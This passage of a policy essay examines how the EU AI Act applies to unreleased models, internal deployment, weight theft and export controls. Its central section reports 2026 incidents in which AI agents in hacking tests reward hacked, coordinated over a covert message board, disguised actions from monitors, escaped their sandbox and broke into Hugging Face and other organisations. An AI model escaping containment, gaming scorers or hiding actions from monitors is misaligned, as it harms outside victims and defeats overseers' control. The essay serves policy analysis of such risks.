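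A provider may argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. According to the FAQ, if the Commission rejects the argument, the duties for systemic risk apply "from the moment the model meets the compute threshold". A model meets the threshold during training, perhaps months before release. The FAQ applies the duties to companies that place a model on the Union market, so a provider might learn only later that the duties had already applied for some time.

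The voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025, which model providers can follow to show they comply with the Act, goes further than the Act in places. Signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The Code also counts a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But it requires a detailed Model Report only when the company places the model on the market. Before then, the AI Office mainly has the company's general safety framework, which describes how it handles risk across its models. Signatories must reassess a model when its abilities change materially, but they decide what counts as material.

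The Commission's enforcement powers don't close this gap. They include evaluating models before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but the AI Office can use that power only if it knows the model exists and the company has duties under the Act that an evaluation could check. Incident reporting also depends on what the Act covers. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in, and Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act made that incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

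### One model through five stages

A company in California already sells chatbots in the EU and has engineers in Dublin. It plans a new general-purpose model that will take 3 × 10^25 operations to train, three times the threshold. It first trains the model and uses it in the United States, then gives it to the Dublin office. Later it puts the model's output into a European product, and finally it releases the model itself.

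| Stage | Narrow reading | Commission's guidelines | Pistillo's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run in the United States | No duties | Notice, if the company intends to release the model in the EU | No duties from internal use, which hasn't started |
| Use by staff in the United States | No duties | Model duties only if the work is essential to a product or service for others, or affects rights in the Union | No duties while the system and its output stay abroad |
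| Use by staff in Dublin | Rules for systems only | The same test as for American staff | Model duties and rules for systems |
| Output used in a product sold in the EU | Rules for systems, if the output counts as used in the Union | Model duties if the work is essential to the product | Rules for systems, with model duties less certain |
| Release in the EU | Model duties | Model duties | Model duties |

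**Training in the United States.** If the run takes 90 days at a steady rate, it passes the threshold on day 30. The company knew this from its plans, so if it already intends to sell the model in Europe, the two weeks for notice arguably start no later than day 1. Under the Commission's interpretation, the company should notify it by about day 14. On a strict version of the narrow reading, the company can wait until release, although Article 52 makes little sense on that reading. Pistillo's argument adds nothing yet because nobody is using the model.

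**Staff use in the United States.** Engineers in California connect the finished model to the company's code and use it every day. Pistillo would say that the company has deployed a system, but Article 3(11) requires own use "in the Union", so the company hasn't put that system into service under the Act. The Commission could object only if the work was essential to something the company provides to others, or if it affected people's rights in the Union. So when American staff use the model for their own research, both readings give the same result as the narrow one. METR's Frontier Risk Report estimated that companies' internal models were about two months ahead of public ones on average. The period of internal use before release may therefore be short for a model that the company does release, but it is indefinite for one that the company never releases.

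Once the company lets its Dublin engineers log in, the readings lead to different results. Pistillo would now treat the model as placed on the market. The company would take on all the duties for models with systemic risk and would also have to publish a summary of the training data, even though it may want to keep the model's existence secret. On the narrow reading, the company has put a system into service, and an assistant that only writes code brings few duties. The Commission would ask whether the engineers' work is essential to a product or service for others.

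The company can avoid Pistillo's result by blocking the model in Dublin, but its engineers there would lose their best tool, and it might prefer to hire in California next time. The developer in Lyon cannot do this if all its staff work in France. On Pistillo's reading, it would take on the duties when its engineers started using a new model, while its American rival could use a similar model at home without those duties. This broader reading protects people better against what happens inside European companies, but it brings back some of the handicap that market-triggered rules were supposed to remove.

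Suppose a company blocks access to its internal model from Dublin, but its Californian engineers use the model to write software for a chatbot that runs on an older model and is sold in the EU. Article 2(1)(c) may cover the internal system, because its output is used in the Union. Pistillo's example is research that an internal system produces abroad and the company's European staff then use. Code inside a product for European customers looks similar, although a company could argue that customers use the chatbot and not the code.

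Even if point (c) applies, it covers the system, and Recital 97 counts the model inside as placed on the market only if the company has put the system into service or made it available on the market. The company may have done neither with a system that runs only in California. Here the Commission's test might go further than Pistillo's main argument, because it depends on the purpose of the internal work rather than on point (c). If the chatbot couldn't be sold without the internal model's work, the Commission could treat the internal model as placed on the market even though its users are all in America, but the company could challenge this in court.

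The AI Office may also learn of the hidden model through the chatbot. If the older model behind the chatbot has systemic risk and the company has signed the Code, that model's Model Report must describe in broad terms how the company plans to develop it over the next six months, including by using other AI models. The AI Office could infer from the report that the company has a stronger internal model, but not how dangerous it is.

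When the company offers the new model to European customers through an API, the model duties apply on every reading of the Act. A signatory must also explain in its Model Report how it has used the model so far, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The AI Office can then expect a detailed account of what the engineers in California did with the model, which may already have helped to train its successor.

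## Accidents during training and testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models, including an unreleased one, could hack. The models escaped the closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The Next Web called it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's working systems. Within days, Anthropic disclosed three more cases. When the Hugging Face attack happened, lawyers were still arguing over how the EU AI Act treats unreleased models.

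### The break-in at Hugging Face

Most of the attack came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls it Internal Model 1. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's commercial models.

Both were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a flaw in a piece of software and bring back a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it puts on its products to see the most the models could do.

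Agents that were stuck began looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant them to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages for one another. From 8 July they had access to the internet, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one machine, read some internal data, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also copied private test data into a public dataset. Others got into a customer's application running on Modal, another cloud company. From 13 July the agents turned back to OpenAI's network and gained administrator control of a research cluster.

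OpenAI noticed on 19 July. By then Hugging Face had found and contained the attack by itself. It had also published a notice on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing whose agent was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

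OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signals. In May, agents in training runs were already leaving each other messages, and one used a stranger's Hugging Face credentials to look for a file. An internal team saw some of this late that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on call traced it to ExploitGym but advised that the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again.

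### What the investigators concluded

OpenAI blames the models' behaviour as well as its own security. The models tended to reward hack, meaning they got high scores in ways the designers didn't intend. OpenAI found that agents probed the test machinery increasingly often over a training run that contributed to Internal Model 1, and the training rewarded them for it. The agents rarely gave up on impossible tasks, and they took on goals from other agents without much suspicion. One agent had doubts about attacking a real company, but dropped them when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. Some agents refused to take part.

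The attack was also pointless. Most of the agents already had the flags for their tasks days earlier, but they kept looking for a way to fool the automated scorer because they expected it to check how they had got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check this.

Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents' records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. The investigators think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on their search for solutions online. They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully disguised some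 of what it was doing. The disguises were all small, but investigators of future accidents will depend on the same kind of record.

The investigators acknowledge that this outside check had limits. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July. The earlier training incidents, the later attack on OpenAI's own network and the company's plans for fixes were out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published text, though the investigators say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stand by their conclusions. Their report is good evidence on what the agents did, but the only account of why OpenAI took so long to notice comes from OpenAI.

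According to OpenAI, the company already used software to read its models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but hadn't switched it on for these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, though that estimate benefits from hindsight because OpenAI improved the software after studying this incident. The tests also ran without the standing instructions and software that customers get with the public ChatGPT. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they had these protections.

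### Anthropic's three breaches and OpenAI's second escape

On 30 July Anthropic said that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the cases by reviewing about 141,000 test runs. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* attributes the break-ins to a faulty set-up at Irregular, a company running the tests with Anthropic. Claude was meant to work in a simulated network but was connected to the real internet. Anthropic said that the attacks used fairly simple techniques.

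The Anadolu news agency identified the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and reported that the faulty tests dated back to April. If so, months passed before anyone at Anthropic knew that its models had attacked real organisations. Unlike the swarm of agents at OpenAI, these models did not have to escape, because a person had configured the test wrongly.

OpenAI had another escape on 20 September. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent in a training run got past the limits on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped the run. The escape did far less harm than July's, but it happened after OpenAI had spent weeks tightening its controls.

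### What a sale had to do with it

Almost nothing in these events depended on a sale. OpenAI could have trained Internal Model 1, given it a hacking test and lost control of it without having any customers. Hugging Face was harmed because it owned computers that the agents were trying to get into, so a rule protecting buyers of OpenAI's products would not have helped it.

OpenAI already had products on the EU market and had signed the Code of Practice. When European officials wanted answers afterwards, the AI Office could therefore write to the company as a provider and threaten a fine based on its worldwide turnover.

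Suppose instead that the Seoul company had the same accident before it sold anything in Europe, and its agents broke into a hospital's network in Lyon. The AI Office could ask for an explanation, but the company might not have to give one, even though the patients would suffer just as much as if it did sell there.

### The Commission's questions

Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they told the public, according to The Indian Express. The Commission could do little more than talk to them then, because its enforcement powers over general-purpose models did not begin until 2 August. The unit that would use those powers had 36 people.

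On 29 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Besides requests about training data, it sent a set on safety, which Mondaq says covered security, outside evaluation of models, and monitoring after release. These requests are binding. A company that ignores one or gives misleading answers risks a fine, and the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself.

On 9 October, the European Commission held a special meeting of the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on the Act, to discuss incidents of loss of control. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, explained the requests to the panel. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had gone to makers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one question was whether those models run in environments they cannot break out of.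 The experts were worried that many incidents go unreported.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both had volunteered documents over the summer, which the AI Office had found insufficient.

Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic again on Friday 6 November with more specific questions about how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that the Commission had received incident reports from the companies but lacked an overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She also said the companies don't always know what their own agents are doing.

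Both companies replied by 24 November. In early December, Bloomberg reported in the article Mint carried that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. About four and a half months after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission had not officially opened a case or found that either company broke the law.

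### Whether the Act applied

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes testing before release, and Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, thinks this exclusion covers accidents during testing. "The AI Act very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity," he told Euronews, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escaped during development. He thinks the law's drafters never foresaw the problem.

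A Commission official, speaking anonymously to Euronews, agreed that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing. But if a model escapes and affects the EU market, "then the AI Act becomes enforceable". Euronews noted that Hugging Face works worldwide and that the incident affected customers in the EU. The Commission compares the case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

The comparison makes the policy easy to understand but doesn't supply a legal basis, because Article 2 doesn't include an effect on the market among its triggers. The Commission could argue that Article 2(8) keeps testing in real-world conditions within the Act, and that this covers an escaped agent. However, "testing in real-world conditions" most naturally describes a trial that a company chooses to run outside the laboratory. Scannell's reading fits the wording better, at least for a model that nobody has offered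 for sale.

The people who spoke to Bloomberg said the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55, which sets the duties for models with systemic risk, requires providers to assess and reduce risks from developing such models as well as from selling them. If OpenAI sells a model in Europe and developed it carelessly, the AI Office has a case about that model, whether or not the Act covered the careless test.

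This works for GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI was selling it in the EU, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents did reproduce part of the attack and copy private data. It works much less well for Internal Model 1, which did most of the damage and which OpenAI had no plans to release. The Commission would have to argue that the internal model was essential to a product, or that OpenAI's general risk management framework was inadequate for the models it does sell. A company that ran its dangerous tests only on internal models would be harder for the Commission to reach.

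### Which accidents a company must report

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". Bastians and Herbosch argue that this duty covered the Hugging Face break-in but might not cover the next one. The duty might not have applied if Internal Model 1 had acted alone, because OpenAI could have said that the model was never on the market. It also might not have applied if the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own network, as they did from 13 July, because there would have been no outside victim.

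The Act's definition of a serious incident sets a high bar, covering deaths and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of the laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, applies it to a case in which OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and filled it with their messages. On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious-incident report about it. Hennis, who writes for a firm that sells compliance training, finds nothing in the published accounts that meets the definition, since nobody was hurt and no essential service stopped.

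He thinks OpenAI reported anyway because the Code of Practice makes reporting easier. Signatories to the Code recognise that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The Code, unlike the Act, also has a category for near misses. A signatory must consider near misses when it identifies risks, and sometimes has to reassess its whole safety framework because of them. But it tracks them itself and doesn't have to report each one to the AI Office.

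Nobody has said publicly when OpenAI filed the wiki report or which provision it relied on. Reuters reported that the company's leaders had known of the episode for weeks before they said anything publicly. OpenAI probably reported more than it had to, which can be read in its favour. But this also means that the Commission relies on companies choosing to report accidents near the threshold, and Virkkunen's remark about the press suggests that they don't always do so.

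### Pauses that no law required

After the break-in, OpenAI locked away the weights of Internal Model 1. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on its latest models intended for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August while it tested the new controls in smaller experiments. OpenAI says the work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research".

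The company also now requires software to read the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. When one of the most severe alarms goes off, staff are expected to stop the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In June, the staff on call had looked at an alarm about the same test and let the test continue.

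Anthropic announced on 31 August that it had halted cybersecurity evaluations run by outside companies and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping training, testing and other use of its most capable models with tools, except for any work it chose to exempt. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to the escape on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents probed American government websites.

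These pauses are evidence against the claim that no company in a race can slow down. Both companies paused without being ordered to, even though the race objection treats time as a developer's scarcest resource. But each company decided alone when it was safe to start again. The second escape at OpenAI came 23 days after the company restarted its largest run. No outside body had checked whether the August controls were good enough, and a company under more pressure from investors might have shortened the pause or skipped it.

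### The reply that existing law is enough

Breaking into someone's computers was a crime long before the AI Act. A defender of lighter regulation can fairly argue that the gap in the Act hardly matters, because Hugging Face could go to the police and to court whether or not OpenAI had sold anything. Computer-crime law protects the owner of the computers, so it applies whether the attacking model was in training, in testing or on sale, and even if its developer has no customers.

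It is hard to find anyone to convict, because the main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission. No one at OpenAI meant the incident to happen, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that the company had "no malicious intent". Prosecutors would have a stronger case against a developer that knew its agents were attacking strangers and let them continue.

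Civil cases and regulators offer more recourse. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer-crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, has demanded documents from both companies, and Virkkunen says several American states are also investigating. A court might find the company negligent for running a hacking test without the monitoring it used elsewhere, and other developers would take notice.

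Liability still depends on the victim finding out who did it. Hugging Face knew only that an autonomous agent had attacked it. OpenAI identified the source from its own records, after its own alarm, and a less honest developer could have said nothing. The organisations that Claude broke into learned the cause, if at all, because Anthropic chose to search its old test runs.

Damages are also limited to what a company can pay. If an accident could do €200 billion of harm and the developer is worth €20 billion, it can pay at most a tenth of the damages, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to be careful. The Hugging Face break-in did far less harm than that, but OpenAI itself called it a "warning shot" for losses of control that could be much worse.

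Finally, a lawsuit requires a loss, and there was little for anyone to sue over in late May, when OpenAI's staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Prosecutors would have been unlikely to pursue a crime, and Article 55 probably didn't require a report at that stage either. A rule would have to apply to training itself to catch the problem that early, and some American state laws come closer to doing so.

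## Theft of model weights

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents copied private code from Hugging Face's servers. An intruder in an AI company's servers can copy a model the same way, whether or not the company has sold it. A rule triggered by putting a model on the market does not apply to a thief who sells nothing, such as a criminal group using the copy to look for security flaws in banks or a foreign intelligence service using it for its own research. The AI Office might fine the company that lost the model, but the thief would still have the copy.

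The copy also lacks most of the safeguards that made the model fit to sell, because filters, account checks and usage logs run on the developer's computers. It keeps its trained refusals, but whoever holds the weights can train them out. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, called the safeguards on models that anyone can download "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The same applies to a stolen copy. Anthropic could spot and ban customers who had used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development, partly because they had to use it on Anthropic's own system.

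A market-triggered rule can reach a thief who sells the model in the market it covers. Suppose a rival steals the Seoul company's weights, trains the model a little further and offers it in Europe under its own name. The rival is then a provider with the usual duties, and the AI Office can ask how it tested the model. But the AI Office may never find out where the model came from, and it has little power over what the rival does with the stolen original at home.

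### One terabyte

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, takes up one terabyte. It fits on a portable drive, and copying it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes a little over two hours.

Training a model costs far more than running a stolen copy. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A thief could therefore have produced about 750,000 words for under $5. The thief would still need suitable chips and the model's architecture, the plan for how the weights fit together, but RAND thought a thief might infer the architecture from the weights.

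A terabyte of weights fits easily on a drive but is large compared with a model's normal output. If a company capped the data leaving its model servers at one megabyte per second, they could still send more than 100,000 words of answers every second, but a thief would need eleven and a half days to extract the weights. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought such caps extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and harmful to legitimate use. According to RAND, the most capable hacking groups typically stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them, so an eleven-day delay helps only if the company is looking for the intruder.

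### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed about 30 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies. It listed 38 ways to steal weights or help steal them, including unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. Some are cheap: a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. RAND then asked which attackers could manage each method, and defined five security levels by the attackers that a system would probably keep out:

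- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** most professional hackers who make a moderate effort or don't aim at one particular target.
- **SL3:** criminal syndicates, and insiders such as a disgruntled employee.
- **SL4:** most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, which can run more than 100 of them a year.
- **SL5:** most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

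The measures get more intrusive at each level. At SL2 the company keeps the weights on a limited number of monitored servers. At SL3 even authorised staff can reach them only through software that makes copying difficult, and at SL4 the company has to build key protections into hardware because it no longer trusts software alone. At SL5 it keeps the weights on a network disconnected from the outside world except when customers are using the model. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community.

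The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed widely about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The higher levels are therefore informed guesses. They still cover a model's whole life, because RAND considered training, research and internal use as well as sale to customers.

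### Protection in practice

AI companies don't publish the security level they have reached. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. This is one person's guess, but if it is right, most of these companies couldn't count on stopping a criminal syndicate, let alone a state. RAND's definition of SL2 also leaves out insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks at that level.

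In July 2026, Transformer called AI companies' cybersecurity "lacking, to put it mildly". That month, OpenAI's agents took administrator control of one of the company's research clusters, and OpenAI noticed only days later. A human intruder with that much control and time could have looked for model weights to copy.

*Securing AI from exfiltration* describes the SL5 Task Force, which is building prototypes in the hope of turning SL5, the highest security level, into a standard that companies can adopt. It also says that the companies' security teams want stronger protection but are trying not to slow development.

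Attackers have better tools than they had in 2024. RAND treated a large stock of unknown software flaws as something only leading states have. A model such as Mythos Preview could give criminals part of that advantage. Defenders can use the same models to find and fix the flaws first, so it isn't obvious which side gains more.

Few thefts of model weights are publicly known. RAND counted one clear case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Meta's language model leaked online in March 2023, and the head of the French company Mistral confirmed a leak in January 2024. There seems to be no public case of hackers stealing the weights of a leading closed model.

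A lack of public reports is only weak evidence that model weights haven't been stolen. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of never became public. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so a victim may not notice the theft. Companies that now build leading models have had other secrets stolen. In Operation Aurora, attackers tricked employees with fake messages and stole trade secrets from Google and other American companies, and the group Lapsus$ took source code from Microsoft.

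### Copying without stealing

A rival can also imitate a model through its public interface by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. The rival has to pay for its own training run and gets an approximation of the original. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) reports that researchers at Xint found a flaw in an OpenAI service that let them move a model's reasoning traces, the written steps behind its answers, from one model to another. That could make distillation cheaper.

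Distillation normally depends on access that the developer has chosen to give. A rival that distils a model this way is a customer, so the developer can log its queries, limit their number and close its account. An outsider can't distil a model that the developer has never offered to anyone. Theft works on both released and unreleased models, and it gives the thief the model itself.

Some developers publish their weights. Chinese companies do this with many of their best models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3. The AI Act's duties begin when a commercial developer uploads the weights, because the upload counts as placing the model on the market. After that, the developer has no more control over the copies than a company whose weights were stolen, but it chose to publish them and could test the model first.

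### What European law requires, and from when

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to "ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure, as quoted in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The article doesn't define "adequate" or specify when protection must begin. *Recital 115*, on the European Commission's website, mentions model theft and accidental leaks and says protection should last, "if appropriate, along the entire model lifecycle".

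Like the Act's other lifecycle duties, this duty therefore covers a model still in training if the company later sells it in the EU. Whether it covers a finished model that the company keeps for its own use is part of the dispute over internal deployment. Such a model is never covered under the narrow reading but sometimes is under the broader ones.

A theft can prevent the duty from applying. Suppose the Seoul company discovers in the last week of training that someone has copied its new model, and decides not to release it. The company never places the model on the market, so on the narrow reading the AI Office has no duty to enforce for that model, even though the thief has a copy. If the company sells other models in Europe, the AI Office could still ask how well it protects those.

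The Code of Practice is more specific. In the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), signatories promise to protect a model throughout its lifecycle, until they publish its parameters (its weights) or securely delete them. A company that takes an old model off the market therefore has to keep guarding it. Signatories will:

- keep a register of every device and place that holds a copy of the parameters;
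- set up alerts for copying to devices the company doesn't manage;
- encrypt the parameters in storage and in transit, and decrypt them only for legitimate use;
- check the backgrounds of staff and contractors who might get access to them;
- isolate models so that they can't copy themselves out.

These measures apply to "unreleased model parameters", which seems to mean parameters the developer hasn't published. If so, they cover a model that customers use through an API, as well as one that nobody outside the developer has seen. Signatories may introduce the measures in stages as a model's abilities grow, so a half-trained model can have lighter protection than a finished one.

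Each signatory decides which attackers it is defending against, but it has to include non-state outsiders, insiders and "other expected threat actors". The first two roughly match RAND's SL3. The company must also prepare for foreign intelligence services only if it expects them, so a company that would rather not pay for SL4 has a reason not to expect them. The AI Office sees the details of this choice in the Model Report, which arrives around the time of release.

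A signatory also doesn't have to protect a model whose abilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This commitment in the Code doesn't specify whether "inferior" means inferior overall or in every dangerous skill. Moonshot claims that Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects but concedes that it trails the best American models, so a model can be inferior overall without being inferior in every skill.

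### American export controls

Export controls can apply even when nothing is sold in the country that makes them. They require a licence to send controlled goods or technology abroad, and under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export. They could therefore cover a model long before its release.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of advanced closed models anywhere in the world, and officials would normally refuse one outside a short list of allied countries, according to the National Law Review. The rule also covered weights trained abroad in facilities built around American AI chips. Because it applied through the chips, a Seoul company that had bought them to train a model might have needed US permission to move the unreleased model to a data centre in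 another country, even if it had never sold anything to an American. As written, the rule could also have covered a copy saved during training, if the model was already advanced enough.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation", but it only stopped enforcing it. The National Law Review pointed out in July 2026 that the text was still in the regulations and that the Commerce Department could start enforcing it again without notice. The department was then planning a replacement that would formally repeal the rule.

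On 12 June 2026 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, used his department's powers in a new way. He wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign staff in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 only days before. It said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, and Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that it switched both models off for everyone. The letter reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way past the models' safeguards. Customers could use such a method through the public interface without stealing the weights.

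A second letter on 26 June let approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the letter said Lutnick had found "appropriate safeguards" against diversion, but it remained unclear what they were. Lutnick later withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported.

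The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal novelties in the order. The department had never before treated a model itself as controlled technology, rather than its weights or source code. It had also said in three published opinions that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which it would hardly need if it already had that power. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the letter and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

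The June letter named two models, both already released. If its legal theory holds, the department could send a similar letter about a model still in training and bar the foreign engineers building it, but it would first have to know the model exists.

The licence requirements restrict what a company may do with its model but don't specify how it must guard the weights, and a thief would ignore the restrictions. The requirements can reduce the number of people with access, which makes theft a little harder, but a company could comply fully and still keep its weights on a badly protected server.

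### What strong security costs

Researchers need to work with weights to improve a model, and every barrier slows them down. RAND says that SL4 sacrifices much more productivity and convenience than the lower levels. Some of its experts wanted to limit direct access to a few dozen people at most, while others called this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND thinks a company can avoid much of the conflict between security and research by giving staff a restricted interface that lets them run experiments but not copy the weights. This probably works better for testing a finished model than for changing how it trains.

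Security by government order can be blunt. Under the letter of 12 June, Anthropic needed a licence to let its own foreign employees use its best models, whatever their jobs and however carefully it had vetted them. The requirement lasted until the second letter two weeks later.

Heavy security can also hinder outsiders who check whether a model is safe. Under the Code of Practice, external evaluators should have adequate access to a model, including, where appropriate, its inner workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. But each additional person with that access gives a thief another possible route to the weights, so under the Code, companies should secure the tests accordingly. Researchers who could read the weights can expect background checks.

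National secrecy is harder to work around. Companies may black out parts of the reports they send to the AI Office if their own country's security laws require it. The letter of 12 June barred "any foreign person" from unlicensed access, which on its face included the officials in Brussels who were about to gain the power to evaluate models like Mythos. A strict American rule against letting models leak abroad could stop the EU from inspecting them.

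### What a thief gains when good models are free

Some people doubt that theft matters much when capable models are available to download, because a thief gains only the difference between the stolen model and the best free one, which might be a few months of progress. The Code's exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one follows the same logic. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to ban open weights, arguing that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face had recently used open models to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it.

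The argument is convincing for older models that a company already sells. It is weaker for an unreleased model with a new and dangerous skill, because the best free model may not have that skill. When Anthropic held back Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix their software first, a thief with the weights could have started attacking during those weeks. A company can spend less on guarding its weights when its lead over free models is small, but it has to guard them while it tests the model, because it can't know how large its lead in a particular skill is until the tests are done.

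## Military, intelligence and other state programmes

States can buy powerful models, train their own or pay contractors to adapt them, without stealing any. The EU's legislators deliberately left most of this outside the AI Act, and many other AI rules also exclude military, defence or national-security uses. Because of the AI Act's exclusion, the AI Office often has no right even to ask what a defence ministry is doing with AI.

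### What Article 2(3) leaves out

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act preserves the member states' powers over national security. It excludes AI systems to the extent that someone sells, supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It also excludes systems that stay outside the Union if people in the Union use their output only for those purposes. The Act doesn't apply, for example, if French intelligence officers read reports from a Korean military system that runs in Seoul.

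The exclusion depends on the purpose, so it covers an army's private contractors as well as the army. It probably would not cover a defence ministry that used AI to rank applicants for jobs in its canteen, because that purpose is hard to describe as exclusively military.

"Exclusively" matters most when a system has more than one use or changes its use. Recital 24 covers three such cases:

- A military system turns civilian. If anyone uses it for another purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies. The organisation using it that way should make sure that it complies.
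- A company sells a system for both kinds of purpose from the start. The Act applies and the company must comply, but armed forces may still use the system for defence without following the Act.
- An army takes a civilian system and uses it for defence, with or without changes. That use is outside the Act.

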